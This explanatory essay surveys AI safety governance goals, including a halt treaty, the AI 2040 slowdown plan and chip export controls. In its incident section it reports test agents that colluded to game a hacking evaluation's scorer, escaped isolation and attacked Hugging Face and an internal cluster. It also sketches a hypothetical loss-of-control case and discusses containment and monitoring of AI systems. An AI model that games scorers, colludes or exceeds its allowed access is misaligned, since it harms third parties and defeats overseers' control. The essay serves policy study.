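# Policy Goals for AI Safety: What Different Governance Approaches Aim to Secure

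## What is a policy goal for AI safety, and what is it meant to prevent?

AI safety policy is the use of laws, international agreements, technical measures and public institutions to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. People who work on it largely agree on which outcomes to avoid, but much less on what success would look like. For instance, some want a worldwide stop to the most advanced AI, while others want democratic countries to build it first.

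"Policy goal" can mean either an end state or an instrument. An end state is the lasting condition of the world that a governance plan aims for, such as nobody building dangerous AI. An instrument is a law, agreement, technical measure or institution that helps to reach that state, such as a ban on selling certain computer chips abroad. Because the term has both meanings, two people can easily back the same bill while hoping for quite different futures.

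### The technology in question

Most of the debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all build such systems and openly aim to surpass human performance at most intellectual work. Superintelligence, the stage beyond that, is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks.

Training a frontier model takes a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train or run AI. Engineers measure it in operations (single arithmetic steps) or in specialised chips. Governments care about compute because chips are physical objects that come from only a few places, whereas ideas and software spread easily. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that US controls on chip sales depend on the cooperation of Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea.

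Developers train a model, partly by rewarding results that score well, rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. The model may therefore learn to pursue something other than what they intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a well-known case in which a program playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly and never finished the race. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend.

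Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do that research faster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that this was starting to happen across the industry and that progress had been drastically faster since about the summer. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he has a close view of at least one company. If he is right, people will have less time to notice a fault in one generation of models before the next arrives.

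### Four harms

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, divide the dangers into loss of control, misuse, war between great powers, and authoritarian lock-in. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours halting frontier development, and they think catastrophe is likely on the present course. Their list of dangers is less contentious than that forecast, and Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues use nearly the same list in *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, but leave out misuse.

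Loss of control means that AI systems act against human interests and people can no longer correct or stop them. Suppose a company hands most of its research to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Training has taught the agents to seek high scores and hide their shortcuts, and they design more capable models that do the same. By the time the staff notice, copies are running on machines the company does not own, so switching off its data centres would not stop them. Barnett and Scher think that building superintelligence soon would lead to loss of control by default, and that human extinction would be the likely consequence.

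Misuse can happen without such a fault. A developer might release a powerful model with open weights, which means publishing its trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter it. A small group could then remove the safeguards and use the model to design a pathogen. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about relying on better defences, because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against.

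War could begin if a government believes its rival is months away from AI that would decide any military contest. The government might sabotage or bomb the rival's data centres while it still can, and the rival might retaliate. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence also make the race self-defeating. If the winner gains a decisive military advantage and states put survival first, racing raises the risk of great-power conflict. The paper argues that racing also makes loss of control more likely and undermines liberal democracy.

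The fourth harm is the concentration of power. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. A president or company head with sole command of AI systems able to do that work could cancel an election without needing many people to cooperate. If bad values or rulers become so entrenched that nobody can change them, the result is called lock-in. Alignment, in the sense of perfect obedience, does not protect against this harm, because a would-be dictator could use obedient systems to take power.

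Measures against one harm can therefore increase the risk of another. Putting all frontier development inside a single guarded government project would keep the technology away from terrorists, but it would also give very few people control over it and might alarm other governments into a race.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but many began communicating through a shared message board, and hundreds then attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets.

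OpenAI let in three outside researchers for a total of six days, two from the evaluation group METR and one from the safety nonprofit Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had never meant to release.

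The agents' motive was to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and agents stuck on impossible ones looked for a general way to fool the automatic scorer. Within hours they could work out the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained each flag. According to Wijk and colleagues, the attack on Hugging Face seems mainly to have been an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks so that the rest could learn from the result, and a few declined to take part, writing in their reasoning that the attack was unethical. OpenAI had not switched on the check they expected, so the effort gained them nothing.

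The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and took a limited amount of private data. They then gained administrator access to a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. An alert on 19 July led to the investigation that uncovered the activity. OpenAI reported that its customers' data was not affected.

The figures should be treated with some caution because the three investigators relied heavily on AI tools that they called often unreliable, as the records were far too long to read. OpenAI set the dates in scope and could redact non-public information, and the investigation did not cover the quality of its safeguards. The test conditions were also unusual, since the agents ran without many of the protections OpenAI puts around its public products. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT models, the tendency to attack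 infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. The company also concluded that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. These findings are somewhat reassuring about the technology but less so about the company, which had such monitoring and was not running it on these tests. One of its teams had noticed agents using a message board as early as late May.

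OpenAI's first response was to stop frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) then disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned run was still on hold in late August. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued throughout, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI gave two reasons for the pause, the incident and early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might cross the "critical" threshold for hacking ability in the company's safety rules.

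The incident did little direct damage but affected opinion, partly because it was well documented and partly because people extrapolated from it. The law firm Holland & Knight described it as the first verifiable instance of a major AI laboratory losing control of its own model during a structured evaluation. Outsiders had read the agents' reasoning and could show that the agents recognised the attack was out of bounds and joined in anyway. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This was a personal worry, and he offered no calculation to support it. Still, he named the incident and recursive self-improvement as the two things that had convinced him the industry must slow down. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, joined his call for a slowdown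 the same day.

### From harm to instrument

A complete plan has four parts: a feared harm, an end state in which that harm is unlikely, an intermediate objective that must be met along the way, and an instrument that helps to meet it. Delaney and colleagues add cruxes before these four parts. Cruxes are factual questions, such as how fast AI will progress, whose answers would change which policy someone favours.

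The end states on offer fall into five families.

- A halt is an enforced worldwide stop to the development of more capable AI until agreed conditions are met.
- On a slow, shared path, rival powers agree to delay superintelligence and approach it together, as the United States and China do in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which it arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.
- Under a national lead or deterrence, either democratic states stay far enough ahead to set the terms, or rivals hold one another back with threats of sabotage.
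- Resilience means a society whose defences are strong enough to absorb powerful AI as it spreads.
- Dispersed power means that no person, company or government can use AI to gain control over everyone else.

Export controls on AI chips show how one instrument can belong to several of these chains. The United States introduced its main controls in October 2022. For someone who fears a world run on authoritarian terms, the end state is a democratic lead and the intermediate objective is a wide gap in compute. Anthropic makes this case and credits the controls with defending the innovations behind the democracies' present advantage. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) similarly describes the aim as slowing China and giving the United States more time, but predicts that export controls alone will largely fail to achieve it.

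Someone who fears loss of control may seek a halt as the end state. The intermediate objective is then for some authority to know where the world's advanced chips are and be able to cut off the supply. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) makes export controls one part of a global "pause button", with limits on who may buy chips and how many, and checks that buyers do not pass them on. The licensing forms might look much like today's, but a halt would have to restrain American companies too, which controls aimed at China do not.

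The same controls can hinder a slow, shared path, which China would have to agree to. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that Beijing would see a deal preserving a decisive American advantage as containment. Delaney and colleagues likewise find that a larger US lead is worth less in plans that try to keep a balance of power. But much depends on the terms of the controls. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes restricting large chip exports only to states that an international agency has not found to comply with its safeguards. China could then gain access by accepting inspection.

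Controls could also push China into making its own advanced chips, leaving no supply to cut off, whether the goal is a halt or a lead. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) predicts this. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025) replies that China's drive for self-sufficiency began before the controls and that the controls make it harder. Tang and Tran (2026) give FDD some support in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*. They saw no sign that China was easing its push for home-made technology after the United States decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip. This is early evidence from one decision, and it cannot show how hard China would have pushed if there had never been controls.

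### Why "theory of victory" came into use

A policy can help one plan for AI safety and damage another, which is a problem when people in the movement have not said which plan they are following. In a 2024 essay, Corin Katzke and Justin Bullock of the research group Convergence Analysis argued that people in AI governance should each state a "theory of victory", a term they took from warfare and used to mean an end state and a credible route to it. The field had tended to describe its aims as a list of disasters to prevent, and they saw two drawbacks in that. The first was that working towards one outcome is usually easier than avoiding many, much as a new chess player does better to learn one sound opening than to memorise every trap. The second was that a measure against one threat can undo work on another without anyone noticing.

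By their standard, the risk of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, must be negligible in the end state and stay that way. Small risks add up. At a constant 1% a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe within a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The end state must also leave people free to change course later, which rules out a safe but permanent dictatorship. The route to the end state must be plausible and include actions for somebody to take. Persuading every AI company to stop voluntarily is implausible, and hoping that the technology hits an unforeseen barrier gives nobody a course of action.

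Katzke and Bullock drew on the early nuclear age, when prominent people argued openly about end states. In 1945 Bertrand Russell suggested that the United States use its temporary monopoly on the bomb to force the world into a system of international control, by war if necessary. Albert Einstein rejected preventive war and wanted a federal world government. The actual outcome was mutual deterrence, which still does not count as security by Katzke and Bullock's standard because it works only while the nuclear powers behave rationally.

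Nuclear policy has not met this test in eighty years, and perhaps no plan for AI could. Barnett and Scher favour a halt but concede that it is "not a complete strategy". A halt would allow time for research that they think could take decades, but someone would still have to decide when researchers had learned enough for development to resume.

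## What would a halt on superintelligence secure?

A halt would give researchers more time to work on safety. The most detailed plan for one is a draft treaty published in November 2025 by four staff members at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and Scher work.

### The argument for stopping

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can read a model's goals from its weights, the billions or even trillions of numbers set during training, or change its goals by editing the weights. Developers have also failed to solve easier problems. Users can still trick models into breaking their rules, and models still cheat on tasks and lie.

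People can usually retrain a faulty model or switch it off. Advocates of a halt argue that this would not work on a misaligned superintelligence, which could outplan anyone who tried to correct it. It might kill people to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. Developers would therefore have to get alignment right without first learning from a failure in a system that capable.

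Finally, the halt has to be global. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

There is plenty of evidence that alignment is unsolved, including the Hugging Face incident. The claim that nobody could correct a superintelligence is harder to assess, because no such system exists. Scher and colleagues reply that the case for a halt does not need certainty. They say that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and that governments accept far less risk from nuclear power. These estimates are opinions, but some come from people who build the technology.

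### The Off Switch and the Halt

Barnett and Scher divide the plan into two stages. The first is an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would let the world stop frontier AI on demand. Governments could build it without committing to use it, so Barnett and Scher hope to win over people who doubt that AI will escape human control but worry about terrorism or war.

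The second stage, the Halt, would cover both the development and deployment of frontier AI, and would last until researchers had justified confidence that work could resume without catastrophic risk. Scher and colleagues concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that can last much longer because experts disagree about how hard alignment is.

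Some researchers hope to shorten the wait by having AI systems do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues call this an irresponsible gamble, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and systems strong enough to solve it may already be dangerous.

The conditions for ending the Halt are described only loosely, and nobody has yet turned them into a test that a system could pass or fail. Alignment researchers would need a record of success going back years and broad agreement that their methods work on superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse, and leaders could add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. Development might then resume in a single project under global monitoring.

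### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft has fifteen articles, many modelled on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The United States and China would start the agreement, and other states would join later.

Article I prohibits superintelligence and any activity that materially advances towards it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could hardly test for that, so Article IV sets practical limits on compute. Anyone who trains a model over these limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

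| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Developers report their code and data beforehand and use only approved techniques; US and Chinese inspectors on site must both agree |
| Above 10²⁴ | Ban, with possible exceptions for work such as safety evaluations and medical technology |
| Above 10²³, for further training of a model that predates the agreement | Ban |

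These limits are strict. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴. People could keep using models that existed when the agreement began, including versions of ChatGPT, but companies could not train better ones.

Articles V to VII cover chips. States would have 120 days to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips under inspection at declared sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory, and the United States and China could together limit how many the world produced each year. Article X adds short-notice inspections of suspicious sites and protection for whistleblowers.

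Articles VIII and IX restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across many small sites, and improvements in AI chips. Researchers could still work on drug discovery, climate models or robots for particular tasks. States could not fund, publish or teach prohibited research, and would have to punish people who carried it out. Inspectors could interview AI researchers and keep track of where they worked. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make this feasible. Their main precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. They acknowledge that US courts have never settled whether applying such a rule to private citizens is constitutional.

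A state that refused to join could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them from members. If there were credible evidence that any state, member or not, was working towards superintelligence, Article XII would allow the others to act. They would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort they could sabotage the project, seize its chips or destroy its data centres by military force. They would have to explain publicly what they were attacking and why, limit harm to civilians, and stop once the threat had gone. They could not use the action to take territory or change a government.

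MIRI's *Summary* (2026) also describes how the agreement could change. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern by consensus. A technical body under it would test new models and adjust the limits. The members would review the agreement every three years. A state could leave after giving 12 months' notice, but during that year the others could make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence, which greatly weakens the right to leave.

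MIRI does not expect governments to sign all of this at once. The two powers might first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits. They are still politically far from such an agreement. According to The Indian Express, President Trump has called the fear of an AI takeover a "hoax" and suggested that slowing American companies would help China.

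### Why a cap on compute needs limits on research

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of a threefold improvement each year, while Ho and colleagues put it at about sixfold in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). At the sixfold rate, the improvement over three years is 216-fold (6³), so a developer who stayed within the cap of 10²⁴ operations could train a model that would have taken about 2 × 10²⁶ at the start. GPT-4 was the first model to take more than 10²⁵.

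To hold capabilities steady, the authorities would have to divide the cap by 216, to about 4.6 × 10²¹ operations, less than half the level at which the draft's monitoring begins. Sixteen H100s, the most anyone could own without inspection, could complete a run of that size in about three and a half days. The limit on clusters would have to fall by the same factor, to about 0.07 of an H100. MIRI estimates that one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so inspectors would have to monitor ordinary PCs. With a threefold yearly improvement, this would happen after about five years instead of three.

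A fixed cap therefore cannot support a halt that lasts for decades. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed an earlier ban on dangerous AI development. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), it would have member states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. Regular reviews would keep the threshold up to date, but it would still fall until governments had to police home computers. Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to avoid this.

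The calculation may be too pessimistic, because past progress came from companies that could test ideas freely on huge clusters. Under a halt, researchers would have far less compute for experiments and could not publish the results. But the draft's assumption that people can safely keep running existing models may be out of date. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that these models could not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. If Amodei is right that AI systems have begun to speed up AI research, some of them could help to undermine the cap. Inspectors would then have to monitor how people use existing models as well as the training of new ones, which Scher and colleagues admit would be more invasive.

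### Stopping the frontier or banning superintelligence

Advocates of a ban disagree about how much AI development should stop. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told The Indian Express that the world needs an "immediate, indefinite, international moratorium on frontier AI development". MIRI's draft would stop roughly the same work on more powerful AI, but MIRI expects the halt to happen in stages.

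The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked for a narrower ban in October 2025. Its statement, signed by tens of thousands of people, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". The second condition lets the public block superintelligence even if every expert is satisfied, which MIRI's suggested conditions do not.

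The institute also convened the assembly behind the 2026 Pro-Human Declaration, which brought together figures as far apart as Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon. Scripps News reported that more than a million people had signed it. The declaration's principles include telling people when they are dealing with an AI system and keeping AI under meaningful human control. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, told Scripps News that the aim is to redirect AI development rather than stop it. He wants developers to prove that they can control a system before they build it, and he wants whoever reviews that proof to have the power to refuse permission.

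The campaign group ControlAI, which Miotti founded, instead proposes a 20-year halt. Its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, aims to prevent superintelligence during that time while governments build institutions to manage it.

The narrower bans have wider appeal because people could keep the AI tools they find useful and companies could keep improving them. But someone would have to decide which systems come too close to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit systems by what they can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they use compute as a rough substitute and set the cap low. Aguirre's approach would leave the decision to a regulator. A cautious regulator would reject most new frontier models, making the result much like Krueger's moratorium, while a lenient one might let a developer build superintelligence by accident. Specialised tools such as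 medical AI are much easier to exempt, and MIRI's draft explicitly permits them.

### Lives lost while waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might save many of them. Bostrom (2026) begins *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* with a simple model in which people have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence could extend this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If launching it now had a probability *x* of killing everyone, life expectancy would still rise as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%.

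The comparison is between launching now and never launching, so Bostrom goes on to consider a delay. Let *m*₀ be today's yearly death rate (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* the yearly rate at which safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. Life expectancy is highest if the launch takes place once the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

People have a roughly 2.5% chance of dying from ordinary causes during each year of waiting, so waiting is worthwhile only while safety research reduces the risk of launching by enough to make up for that. Suppose research reduces the risk by 10% a year, which makes *r* about 0.105. Under the formula, it is then best to launch once the risk is down to about 19%. That means waiting about nine years if the risk starts at 50%, but launching immediately if it starts at 10%, a level Scher and colleagues consider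 unacceptable.

One reason for the gap is that Bostrom counts only people already alive. Extinction would also prevent all future generations, and Bostrom's 2003 work showed that very long delays can be justified if future people count and the delay makes extinction less likely. In a note published with *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that choosing a date would require considering other important factors. The result also depends on the assumption that superintelligence would make lives very long. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk in his simple comparison would fall from 97% to 33%.

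Bostrom and MIRI also disagree about when a pause would be most useful. Bostrom would move quickly until developers can build a superintelligence, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the real system, and he worries that pausing too early would make people less willing to pause again. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system. In Bostrom's models, the catastrophe happens at launch, but the Hugging Face attack happened during a test. A company that suspected it had built a superintelligence would presumably guard it more carefully, but the incident is still a reason to doubt that an unreleased system is harmless.

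The economic cost could also grow. *AI Risks Are Not Fundamentally Unique*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI able to replace human workers would eventually drive nearly all economic growth, and compares pausing it now to pausing electricity in 1880. MIRI's draft would preserve what existing models can do, along with research on specialised tools, but it would give up most of this growth, which depends on general-purpose systems that do not exist yet.

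### A halt that never ends

People might also never lift the ban. Bostrom suggests that leaders could decide "not today" each time the question came up. Under a strictly enforced global ban, no country could force the decision by going ahead. He thinks a ban is more likely to become permanent if it grows out of a mass movement that stigmatises superintelligence than if officials adopt it for practical reasons.

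*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the reply that people will want to resume development once they have good reason to trust the AI systems. MIRI also wants the halt to end eventually, and describes the agreement as breathing room for research into the safe design of superhuman minds.

This reply is plausible about what people would want, but MIRI's draft makes it hard to restart development. Either the United States or China could veto a higher cap, and the reviews every three years set no deadline for restarting. The evidence needed to restart may also be hard to collect when nobody can train more capable systems to study. The draft's exceptions for safety evaluations would help, but officials would have to grant them for some of the systems they fear. People who think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone may accept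 a permanent ban, but someone who puts the risk at 10% has much more reason to insist on a clear way to end the halt.

Bostrom warns that if chips and algorithms kept improving during a halt, lifting it could release many years of progress at once. MIRI's proposed limits on research and chip production would reduce this risk, but only as far as governments could enforce them.

### Power and defection

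Bostrom also fears that enforcing a halt could push the world towards totalitarian rule. Under MIRI's draft, two governments would oversee nearly all the world's AI chips, might be able to switch them off remotely, and would have a say in what scientists may study. Barnett and Scher themselves see lock-in as the largest remaining danger under a halt.

Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because a private company will probably build superintelligence if nobody stops it, and perhaps one to ten people would then control it. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and shared control between countries as safeguards. Their comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is close and would obey its owners. If it is decades away, governments would be taking on these powers long before the danger arises.

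The most common objection to a halt is that someone would defect, and people often put it badly. *Open Thread 427*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, complains that real-world debate rarely gets past the false claim that a pause has to be unilateral. MIRI proposes that everyone stop together. The harder problem is that one of the two founding powers might cheat.

In the draft, a short-notice inspection needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. Foreign inspectors might also get less access to sensitive facilities such as military data centres, which are an obvious place to hide a project. The two countries would therefore have to rely heavily on their own intelligence services and on the threat of retaliation.

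The temptation to cheat depends on how dangerous leaders believe superintelligence is. A government convinced that it would kill its own citizens gains nothing by building it secretly, but one that thinks the danger is exaggerated may see a chance to overtake a rival that has stopped. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement could fail in this way. Leaders who suspected a secret project might have to choose between trusting the halt and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves.

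## What would a slow, shared path to superintelligence secure?

On a slow, shared path, superintelligence would arrive only once researchers knew how to align it, and no single company or country would control it. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit, published the most detailed plan for such a path, a 90-page scenario titled *AI 2040: Plan A*. Plan A describes year by year how development would continue until the limits were lifted, whereas MIRI's draft treaty leaves the end of its halt largely open.

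The AI Futures Project became known in 2025 for *AI 2027*, a forecast in which a race between AI companies ends in either human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. Its members put the chance that misaligned AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 30%, according to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), a Hungarian news report. They also worry about what happens if alignment succeeds, because they expect that a tiny group of people would then control the world's only army of superintelligences for some months.

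Companies in a race would have little time to deal with either problem. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the group, asked about a hundred people how far ahead the first company to automate its research would be, and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. Around 40% of them worked at leading AI companies. Qubit reports that the typical answers were three months and a third of the lead, which leaves one month for safety.

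Kokotajlo thinks alignment will probably take more than a year, and he gave his reasons in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. A capable misaligned system might hide its faults until it no longer needed to, so tests would miss them. Developers would probably have to stop and redo some training runs on the way to superintelligence. Safe systems may also take longer to train than unsafe ones.

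### From the 2029 deal to 2040

The scenario begins in 2027, but the main decision comes in 2029, after a presidential election dominated by AI. The new president proposes a joint regulatory regime to China, which accepts. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that Beijing agrees because it has similar fears about disruption and extinction, and because it is losing the race and an enforced tie would help it.

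*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises AI 2040's yearly chapters. In the first year, all new training stops, though companies can keep serving customers with existing models. Owners of large data centres and chip factories declare what they have bought and sold, and the two powers send inspectors to each other's sites. By the end of the year, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute. Most other countries then join the two powers in a body called the Consortium.

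Training restarts in 2030 under a capability ceiling that the United States and China raise together. Existing companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek train models up to the ceiling in monitored data centres. By 2035, AI equals or surpasses the best human experts in every field, and the ceiling stops rising.

Alignment research takes up the next five years, and AI systems do most of it. Nobody can fully trust these systems at first, so safety depends on keeping them contained. They run in guarded data centres whose network connections are so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries monitor them, while human and AI teams continually test the defences by trying to break them. Researchers use this period to build systems that are honest enough to help with alignment, then assign vast numbers of them to it. Kokotajlo finds it plausible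 that a billion such systems, thinking a hundred times faster than people, could solve the problem in a few years. If they could not, the pause could continue indefinitely.

In 2040 regulators start to loosen the limits. Governments hand so much over to AI systems that people could no longer shut them all down, and a careful move to superintelligence begins. In Alexander's description, elected leaders still make everyday policy, but an aligned AI controls the nuclear missiles and would refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup.

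### What each mechanism protects against

The capability ceiling mainly addresses loss of control, because it stops AI systems from rapidly designing more capable successors before anyone understands the current ones. Plan A estimates that going from AI that can automate coding to AI capable of taking over the world would take about six years under its proposal and one year in a race.

Under total research transparency, companies would publish their model designs, training methods and alignment techniques, but keep conversations with customers private. Rival companies and outside auditors could then warn about dangerous practices. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the benefit as learning which practices are scary and stopping them. Openness would also guard against the concentration of power, because it would be much harder to train a model to be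 secretly loyal to the company's chief executive.

Dozens of companies in many countries could catch up, because the methods would be public and the ceiling would hold back the leaders. Customers who disliked one model's values could switch to another of similar quality. Governments would also have less reason to fear a rival's sudden military advantage. Their resources would still be unequal, since the scenario gives the United States 35% of compute and robots, China 20% and the rest of the world 45%. China may therefore be harder to persuade than the phrase "an enforced tie" suggests.

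"Mutually assured compute destruction" is meant to keep the deal's collapse from starting a faster race. In the scenario's first year, 0.001% of world compute is about 2,800 H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work), which implies a total of roughly 280 million. By 2034 the total is 60 billion, more than 200 times as much. If governments could suddenly use all of it for AI research, they would reach superintelligence far sooner than if they had never made a deal.

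China therefore puts its new data centres in Canada, and the United States puts its own in Mongolia, where the rival could easily reach them. If the deal collapsed, the United States and Canada would try to seize the Chinese sites, and China would destroy the chips rather than lose them. America's chips in Mongolia would be exposed in the same way. Another option is to give each side a remote kill switch for the other's new chips. Either way, the aim is to return both countries to roughly the compute they had before the deal without killing anyone.

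Friedman argues that exposing valuable assets in this way could cause a crisis. A government that expected to lose its data centres might strike first, and a false alarm could lead to their destruction. By contrast, he says, nuclear forces that can survive an attack give a government less reason to act in haste. Kill switches would remove the need to seize territory, but a false alarm would still be a danger.

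Finally, the plan shares out wealth, because people who lose their jobs may also lose political influence. Fees on compute and robots pay for a "citizen's dividend" to every American adult. In the version that Hamamoto read in October, the dividend rises from $45,000 a year in 2032 to about $1 million in 2035, in 2025 dollars. People outside the United States receive an average of $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035, so the gap grows from about 38-fold to 111-fold. The plan describes this as a concession to political reality, not as fair.

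These sums depend on extraordinary growth. In the authors' economic model, real GDP grows by about 50% in 2032, and countries eventually agree to limit growth to one doubling a year. The limit also has a military purpose. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's would rise about ninefold within ten years. In the July version, only 8% of Americans are in paid work by 2036–37, while in the October version the employment rate is 17% in 2038. The authors are unsure of the exact numbers but confident that AI will transform the economy. Hamamoto reports that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute seriously doubts that 50% growth in one year is realistic.

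The plan gives misuse less attention, partly because Kokotajlo thinks most of it is manageable, apart from biological weapons. It restricts AI-driven industrial growth to heavily monitored economic zones, which would help more against a secret weapons factory than against someone working in a small laboratory.

### Plans B, C, D and S

The plan letters come from Greenblatt (2025), who ranked plans by how much political will they assumed. He put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% with strong international cooperation and 75% with almost no effort on safety. He later co-wrote *AI 2040*, which compares Plan A with four alternatives. The table below shows the *AI 2040* estimates as Hamamoto reports them. The two outcome columns are median guesses by co-author Eli Lifland and assume that someone attempts the plan from early 2029. The last column gives the range across five authors.

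| Plan | Political will it assumes | Chance of avoiding AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Odds of happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | The United States and China accept inspections and a shared ceiling | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China | Washington attacks China's AI programme and spends the extra lead on safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | Washington slows its own companies without a deal | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
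| C: burn the lead | The leading company gives up part of its lead | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | Almost none, with at least 1% of resources going to safety | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
| S: shutdown | Governments agree to halt frontier progress for years | No estimate | No estimate | No separate estimate |

All five authors consider Plan D the most likely. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. His colleagues disagree widely about some of the risks. Under Plan C, for example, Greenblatt puts the chance of a takeover at about 20%, while Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, the lead author, put it at about 70%. Someone who shares Greenblatt's estimate has much less reason to accept the drawbacks of an international deal.

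Plan A remains dangerous even by its authors' estimates. Lifland's figure implies a 28% chance of takeover, and in July Kokotajlo put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. He compared the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but thought every alternative was worse.

### Scenario scrutiny

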